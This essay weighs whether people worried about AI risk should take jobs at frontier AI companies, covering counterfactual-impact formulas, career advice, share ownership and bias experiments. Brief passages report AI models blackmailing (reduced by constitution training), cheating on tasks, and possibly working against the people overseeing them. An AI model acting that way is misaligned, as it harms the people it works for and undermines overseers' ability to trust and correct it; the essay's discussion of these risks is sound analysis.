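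The objection about China is harder to answer. Suppose Chinese developers are 6 to 12 months behind and keep moving at their present speed. If American companies worked at half speed, China would catch up in one to two years, but that would delay American progress by only 6 to 12 months. Slowing by a different amount would change when China caught up, but the delay would still equal the lead. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two. He could get somewhat more time than the current lead allows if export controls widened it, or if Chinese companies slowed down because they had fewer American advances to learn from.

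A coalition of democracies can therefore probably gain only some of the time he wants. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that such a coalition is also too narrow for a danger on this scale, and that the United Nations should help design verification that works between rivals. Agreement among nearly 200 countries could take longer than the year or two in question. An agreement between the United States and China would be quicker and cover the leading developers, but each would need a way to check what the other was training.

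## Estimating the effect of one person's job

Most people at a frontier company will never negotiate a treaty or decide when to release a model. Someone with a job offer from one has to judge the counterfactual effect of accepting, the difference between what would happen if she took the job and what would happen if she didn't. This depends on her replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work.

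Her safety work removes some risk of existential catastrophe, but a replacement would have removed part of it too. Her work may also speed up capabilities and so add risk, and again a replacement would have added part of it. If S is the risk she removes, C is the risk she adds, and S′ and C′ are the same quantities for her replacement, then:

net reduction in risk = (S − S′) − (C − C′)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a safety researcher would reduce risk by 0.001 percentage points, from 20% to 19.999%. A replacement would achieve 60% of that reduction, so her own contribution is 0.0004 points. Her methods also make models easier to train and sell, which brings superintelligence forward by half a day. If a year's delay would reduce risk by one percentage point, arriving half a day sooner adds about 0.00137 points. The table shows how the result depends on her replacement.

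| Share of the speed-up a replacement would cause | Extra risk from her speed-up (points) | Net effect of taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.00014 | Risk falls by 0.00026 points |
| 71% | 0.00040 | About zero |
| 60% | 0.00055 | Risk rises by 0.00015 points |

Although these numbers are tiny, in a world of 8 billion people the first means about 21,000 lives saved in expectation, and the last means about 12,000 lost. No hiring manager could tell whether the runner-up would cause 60% or 90% of the speed-up.

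### Numbers nobody has measured

The value of a year's delay is at least as uncertain. In the earlier example based on Bostrom's model, where the risk starts at 20% and research removes a tenth of it each year, the first year of delay lowers the risk by two percentage points. The job is then harmful unless a replacement would cause at least 85% of the speed-up. If a year's delay lowers the risk by only half a point, the job is beneficial even when a replacement would cause only 60% of the speed-up.

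The formula also leaves out people who die during a delay. For people alive today, those deaths cancel about 0.65 points of the benefit of a year's delay if the risk is 20%. A one-point cut in risk would then be worth only about 0.35 points to them, and the job would do more good than harm in both of the cases above.

80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, asked 22 people it considered well informed whether those who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance capabilities. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* prints their answers in full. One of them explains why time could be very valuable. Suppose an alignment problem takes 20 years to solve without general AI to experiment on and 10 years with it, and humanity would last only five years after inventing it. Researchers could solve half the problem in those five years but would need ten years beforehand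 to solve the other half, and anyone who brings general AI forward reduces the time they have to do so.

Another respondent thought that faster progress did little harm to safety, and that one person could hardly affect the pace anyway. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more would increase the total by 1/6,000. Taken literally, this means that a year of one person's work would make AI arrive about an hour and a half sooner, and the half-day in the example would take eight years. This probably understates the effect of a job at a frontier company, since many of those authors worked on things that matter little to frontier models. A third respondent said that top researchers and engineers each produce large amounts of progress on their own. Someone with a hundred times the average author's effect would make AI arrive six days sooner for each year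 of work.

A shortage of computing power may limit what any newcomer can add. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said that, in the scenario they discussed, the main constraint on faster progress was the time it takes to run experiments. If they are right, an extra capabilities researcher mostly competes with colleagues for chips, and a safety researcher who wins some of those chips may slightly slow capabilities progress.

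AI agents could make each person matter more, because one researcher can now direct several of them. METR (2026) considers it credible that AI has begun to speed up algorithmic progress but finds it "hard to tell by how much". METR (2026) also estimated how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers, but had to infer this from an eightfold rise in the amount of code they produced. If METR has to estimate a whole company's speed-up this indirectly, an applicant has little hope of measuring her own contribution.

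A candidate can learn a little about how replaceable she is from the job offer. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that a company's choice of one candidate is evidence that she would do the work better than the next candidate. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that talent is scarce, so another hire probably increases the total amount of work instead of only changing who does it. For these reasons, 80,000 Hours rejects "somebody else would do it anyway" as an excuse for doing harmful work.

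These are good points, but they apply to both halves of the formula. An unusually able safety researcher does more good than her replacement would, and an unusually able pretraining researcher does more harm. The formula also assumes that the runner-up's work is lost if the safety researcher takes the job. It deducts too much from her contribution if he does safety research elsewhere, and too little if he joins a rival's pretraining team.

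### Comparing the jobs

Nobody can estimate these numbers reliably, so the safest jobs are those that would be useful across a wide range of values. 80,000 Hours recommends some of these jobs in its review, published in June 2023 and last revised substantially in August 2024. It thinks some safety, security and governance roles are among the best available, but advises people to avoid most other jobs at frontier companies unless they strongly trust the leadership. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky co-founded before he joined Anthropic. That gives 80,000 Hours some reason to favour Anthropic, though its advice would keep many applicants away.

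80,000 Hours has become more cautious in its advice about influencing AI companies from the inside. Its 2023 summary listed the chance to shape a company's approach to governance among the benefits of working there. The revised review says that wanting to change the company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join.

**Alignment research** can have a large effect on both halves of the formula. 80,000 Hours guesses that much of it reduces risk on balance, even when it also speeds up AI, but this depends on the project. A method that makes a chatbot more helpful may bring in a great deal of investment, as human feedback did, while a method for detecting deception would probably bring in less. One of the anonymous respondents suggests asking whether a project makes it cheaper to train large models that understand the world and whether the company will publish the result,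 which is much more informative than asking whether the company calls the project safety research.

**Evaluation** adds little to capabilities, unless the company trains its models to score better on the evaluators' tests. Its benefit depends on what managers do with the results. OpenAI's testers could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway. An evaluator does more good at a company that lets testers delay a release, so applicants have reason to ask who can overrule the testers.

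**Security** is probably the safest choice. 80,000 Hours guesses that protecting powerful models from theft is beneficial however responsible the company is. A thief who copies a model gains years of research at once and doesn't have to keep any of its safeguards. Security staff can speed up AI by shortening delays. Anthropic postponed a training run partly to improve its protection against theft, and better engineers might have shortened the wait. But a company that improves its security before training a dangerous model is still better than one that doesn't wait.

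The value of **policy** work depends on what the company wants from lawmakers. A lobbyist at Anthropic could have worked on SB 53, or on the draft federal bill that Calvin objected to. 80,000 Hours thinks governance staff often do useful work but warns that they are helping companies write the rules for themselves and their competitors. An applicant can read a company's past positions on legislation, but she has no similar record for most of the other quantities in the formula.

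**Product engineering** mainly brings in revenue, which pays for larger models. In a 2024 review, 80,000 Hours thought that fine-tuning and applications did less than pretraining to bring powerful AI closer, because the next generation of models would depend more on scale, data and better algorithms. That view is now outdated, because most of the progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 came from work done after pretraining, so someone who improves that work may now speed up AI a great deal. A designer who improves the billing page speeds it up much less, but the work has almost no safety benefit to offset even that.

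Pretraining, the work Coxon did, has the largest potential for harm. One anonymous respondent imagines a stroke of genius that brings general AI forward by six months. If each year of acceleration adds one point of risk, that would add half a point, or 500 times what the safety researcher in the example removes. The same respondent would still find capabilities work at a large company acceptable for someone who significantly improved trust between the leading developers. The respondent's rough threshold is making one company 1% less afraid that another will betray it, though very few employees could tell whether they had done that.

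Another common defence of capabilities work is that it teaches skills the person can later use for safety. One respondent thinks this benefit probably outweighs the harm for junior staff. 80,000 Hours is wary, because people can justify almost anything by what they plan to do afterwards. The defence also fails if the person never moves to safety work as planned, and the same respondent warns that this can happen to people who stay comfortable and keep getting promoted.

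### Why Rogero says no and Carlsmith said yes

Joe Rogero advises every software engineer who asks him against working at a frontier company, including those who want to do safety research. He argues that these companies mainly produce capabilities, and that none is on track to align superhuman AI. In his view, commercial pressure favours safety research that improves the next product, so most of the companies' safety research helps them keep scaling, or gives them an excuse to keep scaling, without solving the hardest problems. He credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with some important research, but doubts that one more researcher would substantially improve the odds.

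Rogero also finds the other reasons people give for joining weak. A newcomer who hopes to warn the public may never see the crucial information, because companies reserve it for senior staff. A whistleblower usually gets only one chance, and may wait too long because the evidence never becomes clear enough to convince outsiders. People who hope to learn machine learning on the job face a hiring bar so high that anyone who clears it could already do good research elsewhere.

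*Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* points out a harm that the formula could easily miss. A reputation for safety helps a company recruit, lobby and sell, so a safety researcher might speed up AI without improving a model's abilities. This harm belongs in C, but nobody can say how much of a company's reputation is due to one employee.

Joe Carlsmith shares much of this pessimism but joined Anthropic anyway. He explained that month, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), that he thought the job might be the best way for him to help, though he was not confident of it. He wanted to work on Claude's constitution, which he thought suited his background in philosophy, and to see first-hand the companies he had been writing about. He accepted shares in Anthropic, which give him a financial interest in its success.

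His decision to join Anthropic did not rest on thinking it had an adequate plan. He described the best plan he knew of as either getting lucky, with alignment not needing major scientific advances, or getting AI systems to make those advances. In the second case, people would have to rely on systems whose work they increasingly struggled to check, and which might be working against them. He thought any company on course to build superintelligence was making this bet or a worse one.

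Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, through its research on frontier models, its example to other companies and its ability to share evidence of danger. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. But he says this comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing, and he is less sure of the answer than he would like. He also distrusts any hope that depends on Anthropic making sacrifices that would cripple its business.

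Carlsmith's case doesn't depend entirely on that judgement, because a job can be beneficial at a company that does harm overall. By default, an employee strengthens whatever the company is already doing. Unusually useful safety work can outweigh this effect, and he thinks it does for several people he knows at frontier companies. Work that is beneficial on balance could still be morally impermissible, but he thinks the work is permissible for at least some of them.

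A strong objection to Carlsmith's job, which he raises himself, is that a constitution may be of little use if the main danger comes from AI systems that ignore their instructions. Later research offers some evidence that the work helps, since Kutasov and colleagues made blackmail much rarer with training that included documents about the constitution. But Lindsey warns that such training often generalises poorly, which suggests that the objection still matters.

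Rogero and Carlsmith agree that AI could destroy humanity's future and that nobody has an adequate plan to prevent it. Both would welcome an effective worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Their advice differs mainly because they disagree about how much safety research inside the companies can achieve. If the researcher in the example removes only a tenth as much risk as before, the net benefit of her safety work falls to 0.00004 points. The job then does more harm than good, even if a replacement would cause 90% of the speed-up. If her work is as useful as Carlsmith hopes, its benefit outweighs the harm of speeding up AI a little.

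They also disagree about how far to rely on politics. Rogero points to public support for regulation and to policymakers who express concern in private, and he thinks a crisis could change policy quickly. He considers it self-defeating to dismiss a global halt as impossible. Carlsmith also wants a halt but would not rely on it entirely, and he points out that people would still have to use the extra time to learn how to make AI safe. They are closer on whether a company would stop if its safety research was failing. Rogero thinks none would, while Carlsmith wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would.

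Rogero's advice is too sweeping for some roles. A security engineer who adds almost nothing to capabilities would do little harm even if alignment research at the company were useless, unless her presence greatly improved its reputation. To advise her against joining, Rogero needs the further claim that she could do more good elsewhere, which is plausible for many people.

### Working outside the companies

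To compare jobs, a person should apply the formula to each one they could take. The researcher in the example reduces risk by 0.00026 points in the favourable case. Suppose she could remove 0.0005 points at a non-profit without speeding up AI, and a replacement there would remove 40% as much. Her net contribution would be 0.0003 points, so she should choose the non-profit, even though her work there would remove only half as much risk as her work at the company.

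A good candidate may make more difference at a government institute than at a frontier company. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation hire for both technical and policy roles but can't match the companies' pay. If their second choice for a job is much weaker as a result, a good candidate is harder to replace. A frontier company has plenty of money, so it is more likely to find someone nearly as good.

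Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR. He had worked under Hubinger and says many of his former colleagues are terrified by the risks of what they are building. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that a company could lose control of its systems without the public finding out. He doubts that voters will demand limits on progress they can't see, so he wants companies to disclose how fast their models are improving, report accidents and near misses, and let independent assessors check whether they meet minimum safety standards.

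Benton's reasoning is persuasive because better information could affect every company at once, while most safety researchers influence only one. It doesn't follow that everyone should copy him, because METR's evaluators still depend on the companies for access, and Benton has knowledge from inside Anthropic that a recent graduate would lack. Some people may do the most good by working at a company for a few years and then leaving, though 80,000 Hours warns that governments and independent evaluators might be concerned about that history, especially if the candidate still owns shares.

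Advocates try to secure the delay that safety researchers at the companies risk shortening. If delaying superintelligence by a year reduces the risk by one percentage point, a law that delayed it by a month would reduce the risk by about 0.083 points. Someone who made that law half a percentage point more likely to pass would reduce the risk by about 0.0004 points, as much as the researcher in the example does before counting the risk she adds by speeding up AI. Half a percentage point is a lot for one junior campaigner, but perhaps not for a skilled legislative drafter when Congress is ready to act. If delay reduces the risk by more than assumed here, advocacy looks better and a job that speeds up AI looks worse.

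Work outside these companies also has downsides that the formula should include. A non-profit may invent a better way to train models, or publish a test that companies use to improve their products. A badly written law could slow careful companies more than careless ones. People who have never worked with an unreleased model may spend years on a problem that the companies have already solved without publishing the answer.

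### Whether Anthropic has too many of the safety researchers

The field is small enough that one company's hiring can change it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counts about 604 full-time technical staff across AI safety organisations. In March 2026, Olson wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people making sure AI is safe might fit on one transatlantic flight. Both estimates are rough, because people disagree about what counts as safety work, and a company's staff list doesn't show how employees spend their time.

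Anthropic has attracted some of the best-known people in the field, including senior researchers from its rivals. Leike moved there from OpenAI in 2024. Andrea Vallone, who had led OpenAI's research on how models should respond to users in emotional distress, followed in January 2026 and now reports to him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Her move helps Anthropic, but it benefits the world overall only if the good she does there outweighs what OpenAI loses after replacing her.

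Each new member usually adds less to a large team than to a small one. If a team's value grew with the square root of its size, the tenth member would add more than four times as much as the two-hundredth. Real teams don't follow this rule exactly, and experienced colleagues can make a newcomer more productive. Still, Anthropic moved more than 100 employees to safety work in November 2026, which suggests that it can fill many safety roles from its own staff. Shlegeris' ten worried employees at a careless company would be much harder to replace.

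Concentration also makes the field more vulnerable to one company's mistakes. If most safety researchers share an employer, they may come to share its assumptions and hesitate to criticise it, and a bad decision by its leaders could waste much of the field's effort. Carlsmith takes this concern seriously and admits he added to the problem. He justifies his choice by arguing that work on Claude's constitution was notably better for him at Anthropic than anywhere else.

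That is a good reason for a few people with unusual skills, but not for someone who could do similar work at several places. An alignment researcher with equally good offers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a government institute should probably not choose Anthropic, because it already has more people like her and could replace her more easily.

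## How pay, colleagues and secrecy affect judgement

Someone deciding whether to stay at a frontier company has to redo the estimate that led her to join, and by then her income, friendships and reputation depend on the answer. In the earlier example, the safety researcher's job does more good than harm if a replacement would cause more than about 71% of the speed-up she causes. If she would have guessed 65% as an outsider but guesses 75% after a year inside, she will conclude that she should stay, and nobody can measure the true figure to correct her.

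Several parts of the job could shift her guess this way. Her shares may lose value if the company slows down, and most of her colleagues share its outlook. If she left, she would lose status and access to unreleased models. While she stays, the company limits what she can say in public, so outsiders have fewer chances to challenge her reasoning.

### What staff own

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* reports that many employees will become millionaires when they sell, but that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. According to Fortune, the shares fell below the offer price within a week but were about 45% above it by 4 December. An employee whose shares were worth $5 million at the offer price would have had about $7.25 million by then, and could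 do little to protect herself from a fall.

Nobody has published what a typical employee owns. The seven founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. KSL values the pledged shares at $112 billion at the offer price, which puts the founders' combined stake at about $140 billion. After fulfilling the pledge, they would have an average of $4 billion each.

In 2025, Anthropic let employees who had been there at least two years sell up to a fifth of their shares, with a limit of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The company was worth $61.5 billion then and 24 times as much when it went public. Someone who sold the full $2 million therefore probably missed out on tens of millions, even allowing for new shares issued since.

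About half of Anthropic's employees have pledged shares to charity under a company matching scheme, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock*. One employee says Anthropic gives three times what early employees pledge, on up to half of their shares, and matches later employees one for one, on up to a quarter of theirs. An early employee with $4 million of shares could pledge $2 million, and charities would receive $8 million. If the match is also in shares, a 10% fall in the share price would cost her $200,000 and the charities $800,000. Pledging gives her less selfish reason to want a high share price but adds an altruistic one.

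Coxon had no Anthropic shares to protect when he resigned. He told Axios that he had worked there for four months, and that employees must stay for six before they own any of their shares. According to Mint, he also said he had nothing to gain from boosting Anthropic's valuation. If he had stayed two more months, he would have owned some shares days before the flotation.

Slowing down does not always hurt shareholders: Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced its delay to pretraining. But if the company stopped building frontier models altogether, most of its value would probably disappear. Shareholders therefore have the greatest conflict of interest when judging whether it should stop, which is the most important decision.

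### Experiments on self-serving judgement

Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, asked pairs of people to negotiate over a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Autor (2006) describes the design in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Both people read the same 27 pages of testimony and guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000. They then had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes without agreement cost each side $5,000 in legal fees, which the experimenters converted into small sums of real money. Some pairs learned their sides before reading the case, and the others only after making their guesses.

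Of the pairs who knew their sides from the start, 28% failed to settle, compared with 6% of those who found out later. Both groups had the same reasons to drive a hard bargain, so the difference probably came from reading the evidence as a partisan. *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* (Stark and Milyavsky, 2019) gives figures from a 1993 run of the same case in which everyone knew their side. On average, people playing the motorcyclist guessed an award $14,527 higher than people playing the driver did, a gap almost half the size of the judge's $30,560 award.

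The effect may be smaller than these results suggest. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment and found a much weaker effect in the same direction. They call the replication a success, although their statistical analysis gave most weight to there being no effect. Verrina (2025), in *Upset but (almost) correct*, could not reproduce the result of a related experiment on self-serving beliefs, and if anything found a bias in the opposite direction.

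In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) first gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting problems. They told half the auditors that the company in question had hired them and the other half that an outside investor had. Those told they worked for the company approved its accounts 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those told they worked for the investor, even though the client was imaginary.

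In a second experiment, Moore and colleagues had members of the public advise either the buyer or the seller of a company. The advisers first gave public advice, then privately estimated the company's value. They earned an extra $3 if their private estimate was within $3 million of an expert panel's, which was $14 million. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. When asked how much their role had shifted their estimates, the two groups admitted to shifts that together explained only about $1 million of the gap.

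The advisers' pay made no significant difference to their private estimates. Some received a fixed $9, others earned more if their client got a better price, and others hoped their client would reward them with future business. All three groups were biased towards their clients. But there were only 56 advisers, divided between two sides and three kinds of pay, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. Loyalty can probably bias people who have no money at stake, but the experiment gives little reason to think that millions of dollars in shares would do no harm.

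A third experiment paid every adviser a fixed $9 and varied how well they knew their clients. Some advisers never met their clients, some sat beside them, and some chatted with them for a few minutes about their home towns and hobbies. The bias appeared again, and closer contact did not significantly increase it. The advisers were also overconfident, as 57% bet that their estimates were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were that close.

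### How far this applies to AI staff

The experimenters assigned roles at random, whereas AI researchers choose their employers. Many Anthropic employees who think well of the company may have joined for that reason. Employees also have years to think about the problem, while the experiment's participants had half an hour, and they work with people who will argue with them.

In other ways, judgement is more open to bias at AI companies. The negotiators could find out what the judge had awarded, but a researcher may never learn whether her work made catastrophe less likely, so she can hold a false estimate of its effect for her whole career. Experience may not protect her either, since *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a field study that found similar self-serving judgements among real negotiators from teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania.

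People at these companies do say that AI might kill everyone, despite any bias they have. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, puts the chance at more than 10%, which is an uncomfortable belief for an employee to hold. Bias is more likely to affect how useful staff think they are, or how careless they think a rival would be in their place. Believing that they are useful, or that a rival would be careless, lets them accept that the danger is great and still keep the job.

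### The argument over Carlsmith's shares

When Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic, one commenter objected to his taking shares, arguing that someone who might one day have to say that further training was unsafe should not stand to lose a fortune by saying so. Another pointed out that people rarely face an obvious choice between money and human survival. The evidence is usually ambiguous, which makes it easy for even honourable people to find reasons for the more profitable choice.

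An Anthropic employee who owns shares replied that the shares had almost no effect on him. He said he did not think about his holdings when he argued internally for something that would cost the company money. He thought his judgement was more at risk from his friends and colleagues, his secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of knowing things that outsiders don't. Moore and colleagues' results support his view that relationships matter. They also give a reason to doubt his estimate of the effect of money, because the advisers in their research seriously underestimated their own bias.

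Carlsmith accepted that the conflict was real, especially for a decision as costly as dropping out of the race. But he did not want to turn down that much money casually. He might give some away, and he also wanted financial security, freedom to choose later jobs, and money for his family and his own projects. He decided to take the shares for now and reconsider as he learned more about the role.

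The charitable case for accepting shares is substantial. KSL cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading American AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving. The philosopher Peter Singer calls this a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. If Carlsmith refused his shares, other shareholders would benefit, and most of them would probably give less away. But intended gifts are not yet donations, and many employees can't give most of their shares before spring. One critic of getting rich and giving later said that time was running out, since the money would be useless if AI destroyed the world first.

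Large donations could also spread the conflict of interest to non-profits. A non-profit that hopes for gifts from Anthropic's staff has a reason to avoid offending them, and it would receive less if its criticism succeeded in slowing the company.

Carlsmith also asked what rule companies should adopt. If safety staff had to give up their shares without compensation, they would earn far less than colleagues doing capabilities research, and talented people might choose capabilities work instead. Companies could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total amount in cash. That seems the best answer for people who assess risks or can delay a release. It would cost the company little relative to its value, and no one would have to give up a fortune for their opinion to be credible. It would still leave out executives, who usually have the most shares and the most power.

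### Colleagues, status and access

A new employee may intend to influence the company and give little thought to how it will influence her. One contributor to a debate about such jobs suspected that almost everyone expects to change other people's minds more than others change theirs, though they cannot all be right. Carlsmith worried about entering an echo chamber. He planned to keep in touch with people who held different views, but he would not rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might be right.

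People's judgement can change too gradually for them to notice. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, use the term "moral seduction" to explain why professionals often don't realise how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. A safety researcher might accept a rushed test because the model is not very dangerous, then, because that test did no harm, accept a weaker standard that she would probably have refused on her first day.

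Colleagues can also protect a person's judgement. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* found that the bias disappeared when people playing auditors belonged to groups that put social pressure on them to conform to group goals. A safety team might have the same effect if it respects people for delaying a launch, but would probably make the bias worse if it treats them as naive.

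Access to senior managers is a more subtle problem, because safety staff need it to do any good. Nanda worries that if researchers embarrass Google DeepMind in public, its senior managers may come to see safety researchers as troublemakers and stop listening to them. Nanda may be right about how to influence managers. But staying quiet to preserve influence achieves nothing unless the researcher would use that influence at some point.

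### What staff may say

In May 2024, Vox reported that people leaving OpenAI risked losing vested shares, often worth millions of dollars, unless they signed a non-disparagement agreement. The agreement barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that they had signed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance there, refused to sign although he thought refusing would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

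Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and that he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents he had signed that gave OpenAI broad power to take shares back. Within days, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the agreements, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Two months later, Anthropic admitted that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and said it would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns.

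Ordinary press rules can also limit what current staff say. Nanda expects any large company to let employees speak to journalists or appear on podcasts only if it trusts them to avoid damaging headlines. He thinks someone who used interviews to call for a halt to the AI race would probably be barred from giving more, and might be fired only after repeatedly defying instructions. He finds this normal and considers interviews a small part of his impact. Soares replied that if a company won't let its safety researchers say the race should stop, they should resign and explain why. SB 53 would not protect staff who voice such opinions on a podcast.

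People may keep quiet even when no rule requires it. One former OpenAI employee recalls a vague fear of speaking publicly, although he hardly cared at the time whether he kept his job. Looking back, he often could not name anything he should have feared. Hubinger's case suggests that at least some staff can say more than they expect.

Before he joined Anthropic, Carlsmith settled the terms for his public writing. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, including on Claude's constitution. He can write freely about everything else, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also keeps the communications staff informally updated about his plans. He expected confidentiality, social pressure and lack of time to limit him anyway, and said he would have a strong reason to leave if he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted. These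 are good terms, but the approval rule covers the subject on which he is most likely to have inside knowledge.

### When a job looks like approval

Carlsmith, a well-known writer on AI risk who joined Anthropic, does not believe the company has the danger under control. He wrote that Anthropic itself could play an important part in human extinction, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. But most people who know where he works will never read that, and a legislator who hears that he has joined may conclude that the danger is under control.

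He accepts that his choice expresses some approval, since he feels more comfortable at Anthropic than he would at some of its competitors. He published his criticisms partly to show how limited that approval was. One reader complained that the alarming statements in bold gave a very different impression from the rest of the announcement.

Soares thinks this kind of approval helps sustain the race, and that policymakers would be shocked if all alignment researchers resigned together in protest. Nanda doubts a mass resignation would have that much effect. He argues that many people who work on making models follow instructions or stop cheating on tasks would stay, and that companies could present them to policymakers as alignment researchers. Companies probably could do that, but they would find it harder to replace the reputation of someone who had spent years warning about AI before joining.

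### Safeguards, and the evidence for them

The best-tested safeguard is to write down the weaknesses in one's own case. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, gave the motorcycle case to 98 business students and asked half of them to do this before negotiating. In that half, the gap between the two sides' guesses was $4,700, compared with about $21,800 in the other half, and 4% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 35%. In earlier research, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected it in their opponents but not in themselves.

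Stark and Milyavsky tested 468 law students and found that listing weaknesses reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, but not in their views of what was fair. They also note that other researchers could not reproduce the benefit with practising lawyers working on real cases, perhaps because the lawyers cared more about the outcome. An AI researcher with a career at stake may be more like the lawyers than the students. Still, the exercise takes an afternoon a year, and she could ask a critic of the company to check whether she has left out the strongest objection.

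Only indirect evidence supports writing down conditions for leaving. In the 1995 experiment, people judged the case more fairly before they knew which side they were on, which suggests that a researcher should write her conditions before she accepts the job. "I will leave if the company becomes irresponsible" is too easy to reinterpret. A better condition would be that she leaves within three months if the company releases a model that its own testers could not judge safe, as OpenAI did with Astra. She could give a copy to someone outside the company and agree to let that person decide whether the condition has been met.

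An outside adviser is a sensible choice for that role, although none of these experiments tested one. The adviser should not own AI shares or depend on the company for work, and should know enough to challenge a technical excuse. Confidentiality seriously limits what an adviser can do, since the researcher may be unable to share the facts that matter most. A condition based on public events doesn't require the researcher to reveal anything confidential, but it can miss whatever the company keeps secret.

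Savings make it easier to act on a decision to leave. Carlsmith planned to keep his spending low enough that he would be comfortable if he left Anthropic or its shares lost their value. There is no direct evidence that savings make a person's beliefs more accurate, but someone who has saved two years' expenses has less need to believe that the job is good.

Selling shares removes one motive for bias, and people who judge whether a model is safe have the strongest reason to sell as soon as they can. Selling may not remove all bias, because advisers on a fixed fee were biased too. Disclosing the shares is a weaker alternative. In a 2002 article that Martin summarises, Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argue that investors can't properly allow for an auditor's disclosed conflict of interest, and that disclosure could even make the auditor more biased.

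Public disagreement helps most with false signals of approval, because outsiders can weigh what an employee says against the approval her job seems to imply. It might also help her keep her views. Moore and colleagues cite older research in which people changed their beliefs to fit what they had already said or done. Someone who has publicly called for a slowdown may therefore find it harder to talk herself out of wanting one. The same tendency could make a researcher who regularly defends her employer in public more confident that it deserves defending.

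## Whether it is permissible to help build something that may kill everyone

Taking the job could be morally wrong even if a researcher has carefully and correctly estimated that it would make catastrophe slightly less likely. Many philosophers deny that good expected effects are enough to make an action permissible, and they have argued about scientists in her position for half a century.

### George and the weapons laboratory

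Bernard Williams (1973), in *Utilitarianism For and Against*, imagined a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the older man answers that the laboratory will carry on without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a rival with no scruples who would probably push the research along faster. The older man is making the offer partly because this rival alarms him.

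A utilitarian, who judges actions by the total well-being they produce, would tell George to accept, since his family would gain and the research would slow down. Williams traces this answer to what he calls negative responsibility. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does himself, and it makes no difference whether he or his rival makes the weapons. Williams thinks this leaves out most people's belief that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions.

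Williams argues that utilitarianism leaves out integrity. Some of a person's commitments are so deep that they are what his life is about, and his actions flow from them. On the utilitarian view, George should set aside his opposition to these weapons as soon as somebody else's zeal means that refusing the job would lead to a worse outcome. Williams objects that this makes George a channel for other people's projects, and concludes that taking the job would be wrong.

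Utilitarians can reply that George cares more about his own moral purity than about the people the weapons would kill. Williams admits that this charge of squeamishness is powerful, but says that utilitarians who make it assume what they need to prove. They treat George's reluctance as an unpleasant feeling to be weighed against other feelings, but George regards it as a judgement that the work is wrong. Williams's answer is fair, though it does not show that George's judgement is correct.

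Williams also thought that lives could outweigh such reluctance. In his second example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots one. Williams supposes Jim should probably accept. He suggests it may matter whether the people at risk are actual and present, like the captives, or hypothetical, future or far away. The people at risk from an AI catastrophe include everyone now alive, but nobody knows whether one will happen.

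A safety researcher's case differs from George's because he would reduce the harm by doing the same work as his rival with less enthusiasm, while she would do different work. If her life is devoted to preventing an AI catastrophe, taking the job may express her integrity, and turning it down because she dislikes the company might be the greater betrayal. She also usually has other job offers, whereas Williams concedes that examples like George's arbitrarily exclude alternatives.

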